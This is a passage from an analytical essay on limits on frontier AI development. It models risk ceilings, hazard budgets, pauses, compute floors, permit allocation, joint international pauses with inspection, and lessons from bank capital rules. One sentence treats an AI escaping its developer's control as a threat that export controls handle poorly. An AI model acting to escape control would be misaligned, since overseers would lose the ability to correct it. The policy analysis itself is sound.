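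The ten-level example also assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. A developer in a hurry might check each new system less carefully. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by letting the hazard rise more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. Suppose the developer moves at v levels a month, and the step hazard is 0.04v² a month. Passing through ten levels takes 10/v months, so the total hazard is

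H = 10 × (0.01/v + 0.04v)

H is 0.5 at one level a month, falls to its minimum of 0.4 at half a level a month, and returns to 0.5 at a quarter of a level a month. Under this assumption, some slowing is worthwhile even if nobody learns anything, but slowing to a quarter of a level a month is as dangerous as not slowing at all.

### A developer with three uses for its chips

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan adds safety research to the calculation and asks what a regulator can promise. As in his model of the race, a developer at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

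Capability research goes faster with more chips and with better models to help. Quadrupling the chips doubles its speed, and research with the best model is ten times as fast as with the first model on the same chips. Progress is therefore slow for a year and then very fast, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

Safety knowledge S grows each month by

a × 0.0861 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)]

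where s is the share of chips in safety research and a is the productivity of that research compared with Gan's central estimate, which he calls the fitted value. When a is 1 and the share is the usual 5 percent, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Putting every chip into safety research uses 20 times as many as usual but speeds up learning only 2.74 times.

The regulator promises to keep three companies together within the ceiling of 0.0492 a month, and to let no level of capability arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. This deadline represents the lead over a rival country, and it applies to every level because the rival could overtake at any of them.

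Most of the important numbers are judgments from the AI Futures Project's worked example, including the 18 months and 75 percent at full speed and the year a rival would need to catch up. The group said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe.

The fitted value is based on another of these judgments, the fall from 75 to 40 percent under a system of risk ceilings. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual 5 percent of chips in safety research and no growth in computing power. For the pause to have that effect, the total hazard must fall from 1.386 to 0.511, which requires safety knowledge to grow by 0.0861 a month. The fitted value is therefore how productive safety research would have to be for the group's guess to come true, not a measurement of any real research.

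The paper is also a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked everything it produced.

### Keeping a ceiling and a deadline at once

A developer at the top of the capability range needs at least 4.05 units of safety knowledge to stay under the ceiling, as we saw with the leverage ratio. Gan works out whether it can get them in time:

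1. The fastest possible learning, with every chip in safety research, is 0.0861 × 2.74, or about 0.236 units a month.
2. At that rate, 4.05 units take 17.2 months.
3. If research is only a times as productive as the fitted value, they take 17.2/a months.
4. The developer has 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.

The knowledge therefore arrives too late if a is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57, and no rule makes it possible to keep both promises. Pausing or reordering the research doesn't help, because the developer still can't learn any faster.

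Productivity above 0.57 doesn't guarantee success, because a developer that put every chip into safety research for 30 months would never build anything, and because the calculation leaves out step hazard. Gan finds a sufficient level by designing a policy that works and checking how much productivity it requires.

Under this policy, the developer spends the first 12 months on safety research alone, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled. Capability research that would have taken half its chips now takes an eighth, so the other seven eighths can stay in safety research.

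The policy meets both promises if research productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At exactly 0.69, the first year produces 1.96 units of knowledge and the next 18 months produce 2.78, for a total of 4.74, which is what the ceiling requires once step hazard is included. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is then 8 percent, compared with 2 percent if productivity equals the fitted value.

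Customers get nothing for those 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13 percent of the value of five years of services. The loss is that small only because the developer has far more chips and much better models in the later years. He also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months regardless of the rule. A company with no customers for two and a half years might struggle to pay for that growth, and without it the policy would require a larger share of the company's chips for development.

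A regulator that could be sure of the fitted value could choose a milder version of the policy. The version with the smallest loss has 7.5 months of pure safety research. The developer then puts 21 percent of its chips into capability research and 40 percent into safety, and leaves 39 percent for customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the services they would have received over five years, but about half of those in the first two years. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent.

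If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't settle whether both promises are possible. Most of this gap exists because the lower figure excludes the step hazard.

The gap is much wider if safety methods stop working as systems become more capable. If half of what the developer knows at the start no longer protects the final system, the policy of learning first needs productivity of 1.07, which is more than the fitted value, while the lower figure is 0.49. This is a serious weakness in any plan that does all its learning early, because a method for reading the internal workings of today's models might well fail on models with a different design.

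A slower takeoff makes the promises easier to keep. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the two figures fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but learning first reduces five-year services by 43 percent.

Gan finds the same 0.57 and 0.69 when he starts from a probability of 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75, but he lowers the ceiling in the same proportion each time. If the ceiling stays at 0.0492 and the starting probability is 25 percent, the final system needs only about 2.5 units of knowledge, and the 0.57 falls to about 0.35. So the same ceiling could be easy or impossible to meet, depending on how great one thinks the danger is at the start.

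All of these results assume that developers obey the rule and that somebody can measure the hazard accurately.

### How productive safety research might be

A regulator could confidently promise both the ceiling and the deadline only after ruling out productivity below about 0.69. But Gan points out that nobody has measured this productivity. He cites Amodei's optimism about research on today's models and a 2024 warning from Bengio and colleagues that safety research was lagging. These views could both be right, but neither includes an estimate of productivity that a regulator could use.

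The conclusion also depends heavily on the guess behind the fitted value, that a year's pause would lower the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent. If the pause lowered it only to 50 percent, Gan's formula would put productivity at about 0.70 of the fitted value, barely enough for the policy of learning first. At 60 percent, productivity would be about 0.42 of the fitted value, and no rule could keep both promises. Few forecasters could say with confidence whether a year of research would lower the probability to 40 percent or only to 60.

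Developers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests before and after they apply a safety method. If the chance of catastrophe fell in the same proportion as the misbehavior, halving the misbehavior would add about 0.69 to S. But a catastrophe would probably begin in a situation that the tests had missed, so the real gain could be much smaller.

It should be easier to find out whether safety knowledge lasts. A developer could apply the methods it used on last year's model, unchanged, to this year's and see how many still work. This would help show whether early research can protect later systems, though not how much hazard the methods remove.

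Better evidence would be valuable even if it only raised the lowest productivity a regulator had to allow for. If that figure rose from 0.69 to 1, keeping both promises would mean losing 4.1 percent of five-year services rather than 13 percent.

### Rules that fix how developers use their chips

A regulator that can't guarantee a level of risk could commit to dates instead, by fixing the share of computing power that goes to each use. The risk would then depend on how well the safety research goes.

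Gan compares several rules, each set to delay development by up to 12 months at the fitted productivity. The compute floors put 25 percent of chips into safety research and leave 7.7 percent for capability research. The pause stops capability research for a year and moves its chips to safety. The lag makes developers do research with a model from 21 months earlier, a much longer lag than the nine months the AI Futures Project suggests. The table shows the probability of catastrophe.

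| Rule | At the fitted productivity | At a quarter of it | If safety research does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Compute floors | 16.4% | 59.7% | 80.4% |
| Pause with safety research | 20.2% | 54.5% | 70.1% |
| Lag on research models | 68.2% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Risk ceiling, met by slowing down | 64.5% | 95.1% | Development never finishes |

Gan rescales the danger in each column so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk. The floors, the pause and the lag cause the same delay in every column, but the delay from the ceiling grows from 12 months at the fitted productivity to 52 months at a quarter of that productivity.

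When safety research does nothing, the floors raise the probability by 5.4 percentage points. They lengthen development from 18 months to 30, so the developer spends longer at every level of capability without any added protection. The lag raises the probability by 16.8 points. Doing research with an old model slows development most when models are improving fastest, near the end, so most of the extra months come when the systems are most dangerous.

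The ceiling does badly when research is weak because the developer has to stay just below it for years, and the hazard adds up. This result depends partly on how Gan sets up the comparison. At half the fitted productivity, the ceiling raises the risk from 75 to 82 percent if he rescales the underlying danger. If he leaves the danger unchanged, the ceiling lowers the risk from 94 percent at full speed to 88 percent. The ceiling misses the deadline in both cases.

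His simulated developer is also rather short-sighted in how it complies. It slows down and moves more chips into safety research only when it reaches the ceiling. A developer that anticipated the ceiling could prepare for it, as in the policy of learning first.

Gan tests the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Under all ten, the floors lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and the pause with safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. The ceiling's effect ranges from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. On this evidence, a regulator that knows little about how productive safety research is would do better to require a lot of it early than to cap the hazard and let developers decide how to comply.

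### When to pause

A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but the current system is still running. Gan writes the net hazard that one more month of pause removes as

v = m × A − w

Here m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard remaining, and w is the current system's monthly state hazard. At the start of the takeoff period, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. With the usual share of chips in safety research, m is 0.0861, so a one-month pause removes about 0.117 of hazard. If the developer also moves its capability research chips to safety, it learns faster and the pause removes 0.255.

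A month's pause is less valuable as development proceeds, because the current system becomes more dangerous to leave running and there is less hazard ahead for new knowledge to reduce. Its value reaches zero by about month 16 at the usual safety share, or in month 16.7 if the developer moves its research chips to safety. After that, a pause adds more danger than it removes.

The AI Futures Project argues that time is most valuable late in the takeoff period, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI systems are smart enough to help with safety research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* favours a late pause for a similar reason. In Gan's scenario too, most of the danger comes late, but that is also a reason to learn before it arrives.

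Whether smarter systems change the answer depends on how long safety knowledge lasts. Gan considers a 12-month pause after which the developer repeats its original path:

- If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results last, the best time to start is immediately. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent.
- If research becomes three times as productive by the end, it is still best to start immediately.
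- If half of the knowledge fades over the period but research never becomes more productive, the best start is in month 2.1, and the gain from waiting is negligible.
- If research becomes three times as productive and half of the knowledge also fades, the best start is in month 9.2. The probability falls to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

Even the last case only weakly supports waiting. But Gan may underestimate how much smarter systems will help with safety research. In his basic scenario, better models make capability research ten times as fast but don't speed up safety research at all. If they sped up both equally, a later pause would look better than it does here.

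A regulator that isn't sure when to start a pause should probably start early. In these examples, a pause that comes too soon loses at most three percentage points of risk reduction, while one that comes a few months too late can be worse than none. Waiting is also politically risky. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to pause later might change its mind, or might not agree that the moment had come until developers had already passed more dangerous milestones.

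A ceiling on hazard limits when a pause can start. In the case where research improves and knowledge fades, a 12-month pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8 to keep hazard under a ceiling of 0.15 a month. An earlier pause wouldn't produce enough lasting knowledge to keep the final systems under the ceiling, and after month 15.8 the developer would already have exceeded it. At the stricter ceiling of 0.0492 a month, no starting date works.

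Gan also finds that if a pause is worth having at all, the safest length is the longest one the deadline allows. The current system becomes less dangerous as knowledge builds up, so the later months of a pause add less hazard than the first. This result leaves out what customers lose during a pause, which could justify a shorter one.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

A pause can lower the risk in Gan's model even if safety research achieves nothing in the meantime. Suppose the developer stops capability research for 12 months at the start. Waiting adds 12 × 0.00235, or about 0.028, to the total hazard, but the developer's computing power quadruples during the year. When it resumes putting half its chips into capability research, it passes through the first levels twice as fast as it would have without the pause, and the last ones about a third faster.

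Spending less time at each level reduces state hazard. The developer avoids 0.201 of hazard after the pause, more than the 0.028 it added by waiting. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent. If the pause starts after month 12.8, waiting adds more hazard than the faster finish avoids. A pause that starts in month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points.

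Many people see the same growth in computing power as a reason not to pause. They worry about a compute overhang, in which chips pile up while developers can't use them for capability research and then make a sudden leap possible. The AI Futures Project calls such chips "dry tinder" and warns that they could lead to a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends. It considers this less of a problem for a pause in one country, which would be shorter.

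The two sides disagree about whether speed itself is dangerous. Gan assumes that a step carries the same hazard however quickly a developer takes it. In the ten-level example where haste makes each step more dangerous, a developer that resumed at two levels a month would face a total hazard of 0.85, compared with 0.5 at its original speed. If the developer had learned nothing during the pause, the pause would have raised its total hazard. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, but the worry about speed is reasonable, because a developer that passes through several levels in a few weeks will have little time to test each system before it builds the next.

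*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, adds that investment and software improvements can pile up as chips do, and that holding back one can leave more room for a jump in another. If researchers stop making software more efficient while chips keep accumulating, developers could run more AI researchers at the start of a later takeoff. The post finds that this could greatly increase the takeoff's maximum speed if powerful AI is close.

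A regulator can reduce the problem by limiting the pace of development after the pause. Under the policy of learning first, the developer never catches up, because it may use only an eighth of its chips for capability research. The slower pace also leaves more time for safety research. At the fitted productivity, a year's pause that moves research chips to safety leaves a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the developer then repeats its original path. The chance is 20 percent if the developer returns to using half its chips for capability research, because it finishes sooner and learns less on the way. The law therefore has to limit how fast developers may go after the pause, as well as set an end date for it.

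### A monthly ceiling or a total budget

A monthly ceiling limits the total hazard only if something else limits the number of months. In Gan's scenario the deadline does this, but the two together guarantee only that the probability of catastrophe is no higher than

1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30)

or about 77.2 percent. This is slightly worse than the 75 percent at full speed.

Most developers that obeyed the ceiling would do better than that, since they would be well below it in the early months. But the developer that complies by slowing down still has a 64.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. It accumulates about 0.20 of hazard before it reaches the ceiling in month 13, and another 0.83 during the almost 17 months it spends there.

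A regulator could instead set a budget for total hazard over the whole period. Keeping the probability of catastrophe below 10 percent would require a budget of −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, for all three companies together. Spread evenly over 30 months, this is 0.0035 a month, about a fourteenth of the ceiling.

A developer can exceed the ceiling on monthly hazard while staying within the budget for total hazard, or the reverse. Suppose a developer spends a year only on safety research, then repeats its original path with the usual 5 percent of its chips used for safety. At the fitted productivity, its hazard reaches about 0.07 a month at the end, which is above the ceiling. Its total hazard is about 0.09, a 9 percent chance of catastrophe, which is within the budget. The developer that slows down to meet the ceiling has a total hazard of about 1.04, ten times the budget. If the aim is to prevent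 a catastrophe at any point, the budget is the right test in both cases.

Under a budget, safety research still has to be productive enough for the developer to learn what it needs before the deadline. Otherwise, the developer can't meet both a tight budget and a short deadline, just as it couldn't meet both a ceiling and a deadline.

Under a budget, unlike a ceiling, a developer that has reached the limit can't comply just by stopping development, because its existing systems add hazard every month. It would have to withdraw them, and customers who depend on them would object. In the example with a 9 percent risk, most of the hazard comes in the last three months, so the regulator would find out whether the plan was safe enough only when it was almost too late to change it.

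To get an earlier warning, the regulator could release the budget in monthly instalments and let developers carry any unused amount over to the more dangerous months at the end. If assessors later decided their early estimates had been too low, the regulator could cut the remaining instalments, but it couldn't undo the risk everyone had already taken.

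## Rival developers and rival countries under a cap

A cap on each developer controls the total risk only if the number of developers stays the same. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling on the risk of a catastrophe is 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or 1.64 percent each. If a fourth company enters under the same individual limit, the permitted total rises to 6.56 percent. If every company operates at its limit for a year, the fourth company's entry raises the probability of a catastrophe that year from 45 to 54 percent.

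A new developer might lead the others to slow down, but probably not by enough to offset the risk it adds. In one version of Gan's race model, each developer adds a fixed hazard of its own, so developers may do less capability research when another joins. Total risk still rises with each added developer in his calculations, which go up to five developers.

### Dividing a total limit

A regulator could instead fix the total and divide it. With equal shares, a fourth company would reduce each company's limit from 1.64 percent to 1.23, so existing companies would have to become safer or smaller whenever a new one entered. Equal shares also reward companies for splitting up. If one of three companies became two, it would hold two of the four shares, for a combined limit of 2.46 percent instead of 1.64, so the regulator would have to count companies with the same owner as one.

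Shares based on past scale avoid sudden cuts for companies that already have many customers. If three companies had 50, 30 and 20 percent of the industry's computing power, they would get limits of 2.46, 1.48 and 0.98 percent. But this method rewards the companies that grew fastest, gives newcomers nothing, and encourages companies to buy more chips before the regulator measures their size.

In an auction, newcomers can bid and the government collects what the permits are worth. If companies can trade permits cheaply and nobody hoards them, the same developers should end up with the permits however the regulator first allocates them, so the initial allocation mainly determines who gets the money.

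Whether trade favours the safest developer or the richest depends on whether the permits are for hazard or capability. Suppose a careful developer earns $3 billion from each unit of capability and adds a hazard of 0.001 a month per unit, while a richer rival earns $5 billion per unit but adds 0.004. If the permits are for hazard, the careful developer will pay up to $3 billion for each 0.001 and its rival only $1.25 billion, so the careful developer buys them. If the permits are for capability, the rival will pay up to $5 billion per unit and the careful developer only $3 billion, so the rival buys them, and each unit that moves from the careful developer to the rival adds four times as much hazard as before.

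Even hazard permits can go to the more dangerous developer if it is rich enough. The rival in this example would win them if it earned more than $12 billion per unit, though the total hazard would stay the same. A rich company might also buy permits just to keep them from a competitor. If assessors can't tell careful developers from careless ones, hazard permits work like capability permits and go to the richest developer.

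### When rivals can watch each other

How a regulator divides the total allowed under a cap among developers matters only if each developer adds its own danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger depends on the most capable system in the industry, so a second developer just behind the leader adds none. Under that assumption, a regulator would need one ceiling on capability for all developers.

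The model tracks two firms' capabilities and a safety threshold, which rises more slowly than the firms can increase their capabilities. The hazard begins only when the leading firm's capability passes the threshold.

In one equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the safety threshold and waits there until the threshold or its rival catches up. When the firms are level and below the threshold, they race. Once they reach it, they advance only as fast as it rises. If they are slightly above it, both stop until the threshold catches up. If they are far above it, they race.

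Which equilibria exist depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard under which racing from the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing hazard. The table uses the values from the earlier example, where the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh don't model a cap, so the last column is an inference.

| Effective hazard | What the firms do without a cap | What a binding cap adds |
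|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race | It slows firms that would both earn more by racing, so both have a reason to evade it |
| 0.5 to 1 | Race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other | It rules out the race, and both firms gain |
| Above 1 | Keep pace with safety, unless they start too far above it | It stops a leader that is already far ahead of safety |

A cap is easiest to defend in the middle row. With a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level at the threshold each earn 16 percent more by keeping pace with safety than by racing. But neither can get this gain alone. Fudenberg and Koh describe a case where a firm with a slight lead slows down while its rival keeps racing until it catches up. The firm that slowed down earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start.

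Firms in this region might manage without a cap if they could see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms whose work stays hidden until they release it. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, firms can sustain joint restraint only if the delay before rivals see a firm's work is less than about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a firm that cheats can build a lead large enough to raise its profits by 84 percent. Evaluators inside each company would shorten the delay by reporting its progress before release.

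In the top row, the firms prefer to race, so the case for a cap rests entirely on losses to the public. In the bottom row, a cap may make no difference to firms that start near the threshold. But if the hazard is 1.1, firms that are level with each other will wait only if they are within about 0.1 units of the threshold. If they are further from it, they will race, even though the public may be in more danger.

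A ceiling on capability lets rivals catch up while the leader waits at it. The same limit on pace for everyone would preserve the leader's advantage, so leading companies will probably prefer that to a ceiling.

### Rivals outside the country

A national cap doesn't bind developers abroad. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the American companies halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, and that progress would slow if there were nothing new to copy.

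Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion to his other papers, puts this into a formula. A rival gains a units of capability a month from its own research, and copying closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap G each month. If the leader halts, the rival catches up in

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months. For a six-month lead to become a year, copying must supply about 80 percent of the rival's progress at the start. A four-month lead would imply 94 percent, and an eight-month lead 58 percent. These shares follow from the AI Futures Project's guesses, and nobody has measured them.

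If copying matters this much, better security gives the leading country more time. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the time available from a year to about 15 months. If the leading country then pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead, the probability of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 percent. Slowing the rival's own research by a quarter, perhaps by restricting its access to chips, adds only a month and a half.

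A cap that looks best when only domestic developers are considered can be a bad choice if a foreign rival keeps racing. The common rule in Gan's race model put 0.06 percent of compute into capability research. Under that rule, a foreign rival six months behind would overtake the leading country after about 14 months. To stay ahead, the leading country would need to put in at least 0.85 percent.

The next table shows the probability that either country causes a catastrophe. The first two columns of figures assume that the danger ends when one country reaches the top of the capability range, perhaps because it uses its AI to protect everyone. The last column assumes that each country stays dangerous until it reaches the top itself.

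| Rule in the leading country | Total | Part caused by the rival | Total if both countries must finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| Compute floors: 5% capability, 25% safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |

The ceiling lowered the risk when Gan left out the rival. When Gan included the rival, the ceiling raised the risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down late and the rival has time to build equally dangerous systems with less safety knowledge. An early pause avoids this, but only if the leader's success ends the danger from its rival.

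Gan assumes the rival will race no matter what the leader does. The AI Futures Project thinks China might slow down too, since it wants to avoid a disaster. If it didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. American companies also can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they race ahead, China could steal the same capabilities soon afterwards. These are good reasons to try a cap for a few months, but they don't support one that lasts for years while a rival races.

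### A pause that both countries agree to

A joint pause can last longer than one by the leader alone. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29 percent when only the leader pauses. A 24-month joint pause, which the leader could not risk alone, lowers the chance to 7 percent. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, however, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

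Each country would still be tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. It gets 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. Whether an agreement can work depends on three steps:

1. Inspectors discover cheating at a rate of m a month, and the other country has w months in which it can still respond. They discover it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw).
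2. If they do, both countries race and the cheat gets 1 instead of 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if m is at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for m above 1.5/27, or 0.056.

Both conditions hold only if w, the time a cheating rival would need to catch up with the leader, is at least 6.9 months. At the start of the pause, w is 12 months. It falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, even though neither country openly advances, because chips keep accumulating and a rival that starts cheating later advances faster. After month 18.9, w is below 6.9 months, and enough monitoring to prevent cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

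Halving the cost of monitoring extends how long an agreement can last to month 31.8, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If both countries also do the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, the agreement can last to month 25.5. A country with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so no agreement between them would work at the original monitoring cost.

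Gan invented the payoffs, and the dates are sensitive to them. When he uses the risks from his own scenario, racing is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after about six months, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4. He also assumes that falling behind for a while does lasting harm. In his simulation, a rival that cheats from the start of a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still finishes first.

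### How long a limit stays useful

More countries and groups will be able to build a given system as it gets cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models groups as acquiring a dangerous capability once it is worth more to them than it costs. As the cost falls, more groups acquire it, and stopping them takes more work. A limit can therefore become less effective even if the law stays the same.

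A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long this takes. If a system costs C today, a group can spend B, and the cost halves every h months, the group can afford the system after

h × log₂(C/B)

months. Take a $10 billion system that a cap forbids and a group outside its reach with $100 million. If the cost halves every eight months, the central estimate for algorithms quoted earlier, the group can afford the system in about four and a half years. At the ends of that estimate's range, 5 and 14 months, the answer is under three years or almost eight. Cheaper chips would shorten all of these.

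Export controls that doubled the group's cost would delay it by one halving period, here eight months. Sytsma likewise concludes that such controls delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently. He recommends using the delay to build defences and to control the other things people need to turn an AI capability into harm, which for a biological weapon might include laboratory materials. This advice is sensible for misuse by people, but it helps less against an AI that escapes its developer's control, because there may be no scarce material to withhold.

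### Koonin's case against limits on development

In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) doubts that governments could enforce such limits at all, first because compliance would be hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and count stocks of uranium, but a data centre training an AI looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

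The best reply is to inspect the chips, so that nobody has to guess from outside a building what they are being used for. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan for governments to track chip production and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, with international inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the job into stopping people from acquiring chips outside the system, finding any they already have, and keeping chips inside the system from escaping control. A plan that fails at any of these leaves a way to cheat.

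Koonin's example of a hidden project is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on rented chips. The plan doesn't need to detect such a project today if only much larger training runs are dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that enforcement gets harder as the compute needed to build a dangerous system falls. Koonin's objection is therefore weaker against a cap that lasts a few years than against a permanent one.

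His second objection is that countries break agreements when keeping them becomes a burden. He points to climate treaties and argues that the temptation would be greater with AI because it also brings military power. In his view, open societies would comply visibly, while authoritarian states could cheat.

Gan agrees that signatures aren't enough, so his agreement depends on inspection and a credible response. But two leading AI powers would each bear a large part of the damage from a catastrophe, whereas a country that cuts its emissions gets only a small part of the benefit. The United States and the Soviet Union limited strategic weapons despite their rivalry. If either AI power thinks the danger is small, though, Koonin is probably right.

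Koonin also expects doctors, farmers and other people who benefit from AI to oppose long restraint. A cap on development can leave existing systems in use, as *The Closing Window* proposes, so these people would keep what they have but miss future improvements. Governments could make the wait easier to accept by saying in advance what would end it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a compute limit rises once a stated condition is met.

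### Whether a cap is a cartel

When AI companies ask for limits on themselves, critics see the danger of a cartel, in which companies agree to restrict output so they can charge more. Economic models give this view some support. In Gan's model, developers gain from a common rule, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms gain from joint restraint when the hazard is in the middle range. A company's support for a cap is therefore poor evidence that the cap serves the public.

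In both models, though, the extra profit comes from avoiding a catastrophe, and neither includes higher prices for customers. A cap's effect on prices depends on what it restricts. The AI Futures Project's rule that developers use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers would tend to increase the supply of AI services, whereas a cartel reduces supply. Customers would still see less competition to build better models.

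How the government divides a cap among companies also matters. If permits are worth $40 billion and the government gives them away according to each company's past scale, it gives $40 billion to the companies already in the market. An auction would avoid this. The government should also set the total itself, because companies that agreed on it among themselves would have a strong incentive to choose the most profitable level.

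### Weak rules on part of the supply chain

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that regulating how people use AI can make products less safe. This is a risk of relying on such rules, which Koonin considers feasible, instead of limits on development. In the paper's model, one company creates a general-purpose AI and chooses how much to invest in its safety and performance. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the AI for hospitals, then adds its own improvements, and the two share the revenue.

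Suppose that without regulation the creator brings safety to level 6 and the specialist raises it to 10. A new law requires the specialist to reach at least 8. The creator can now stop at 3, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. Starting from 3, the specialist raises safety only to the required 8, instead of the 10 it would have reached without the law. These numbers are invented, but Laufer and colleagues prove that in a broad class of cases some weak rule reduces safety in this way. A rule has this effect only when the level it requires is no higher than the one the companies would have reached anyway.

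The best reply comes from the same researchers. In their model, rules that apply only to the creator don't backfire. Strong enough requirements on both companies can raise safety and each company's profits, because each can invest knowing that the other will do its part. The researchers study minimum safety standards for ordinary products, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a cap on catastrophic risk. But a regulator that limits only what hospitals or banks may do with AI gives frontier developers a similar chance to leave the safety work to someone else.

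## Which assumptions of bank regulation do not hold for AI

Much of the appeal of leverage-style limits on AI comes from banking, where regulators have required capital for decades. But bank rules have a mixed record, and they rely on facts about banks that aren't true of AI developers.

### How bank capital works

Suppose a bank has assets worth 100, mostly loans, and owes 97 to depositors and other creditors. The remaining 3 is the owners' capital. If the bank loses 2 on bad loans, the owners bear the loss and the bank survives with 1 of capital. If it loses 4, its remaining assets of 96 don't cover the 97 it owes, so it fails. The owners lose their 3, and creditors lose the other 1, or the government does if it has guaranteed the deposits.

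Capital also gives the owners something to lose. Suppose the same bank can make a bet that is equally likely to win 10 or lose 12. The bet loses 1 on average, but the owners can lose only their 3 of capital, so they expect to gain 3.5. With 12 of capital, they would bear the whole loss, so they would turn the bet down.

A bank's capital protects other banks too. Suppose a bank has 100 of assets and 3 of capital, the minimum under a rule that capital must be at least 3 percent of assets. If it loses 1, it has 99 of assets and 2 of capital, which is enough for only about 67 of assets. Unless it can raise more capital, it has to sell about 32 of assets quickly. When many banks do this at once, prices fall, and every bank that owns similar assets loses money. Under the same rule, a bank that started with 10 of capital could lose 1 without selling anything.

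Forced sales are an externality, because each bank ignores the losses its own sales cause to others. Perotti and Suarez (2011), in *A Pigovian Approach to Liquidity Regulation*, compare taxes with quantity limits as ways to reduce it. They study short-term borrowing, which lenders can withdraw at the first sign of trouble. In a simplified version of their model, a bank that borrows x expects to gain

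π(x) − ε(x) × c(X)

Here π(x) is the bank's profit if there is no crisis, ε(x) is the chance that a crisis forces it to sell assets, and c(X) is its loss on the sale. This loss rises with X, the total short-term borrowing of all banks, because more banks then sell at the same time. No bank considers its own effect on X.

A regulator can tax each bank for this effect. Suppose there are 100 banks, each with a 2 percent chance of having to sell, and an extra $1 billion of borrowing by any of them adds $10 million to what each seller loses. The expected cost is 100 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $20 million, so the tax should be 2 percent of the amount borrowed. The regulator doesn't need to know which banks are good at lending, because those banks will choose to pay the tax and borrow more.

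The tax works badly if banks differ mainly in how much they want to gamble. The bank with 3 of capital could pay a tax of 2 in advance and still expect to gain 2.5 from its bet. Perotti and Suarez find that quantity limits control the banks most eager to gamble better than a tax does, because those banks are the most willing to pay it. They recommend combining the tax with quantity limits when banks differ in both ways.

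AI developers also differ in both ways, but for catastrophic risk the gambling probably matters more. A developer that couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, or that is overconfident about its own safeguards, would still pay a fee high enough to deter a more careful rival. This is another reason to prefer a cap to a fee for the largest risks.

### What predicted failures in 2008

Bank regulators measure capital in two main ways. A leverage ratio counts every dollar of assets equally. A risk-weighted ratio counts risky assets more heavily, so a bank needs more capital for a business loan than for a government bond. The risk-weighted ratio uses more information and should predict failures better.

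Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, compared the pre-crisis capital ratios of about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets in 2006. During the financial crisis, 37 failed or needed government help. Their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a large difference given that the later international minimum was 3 percent.

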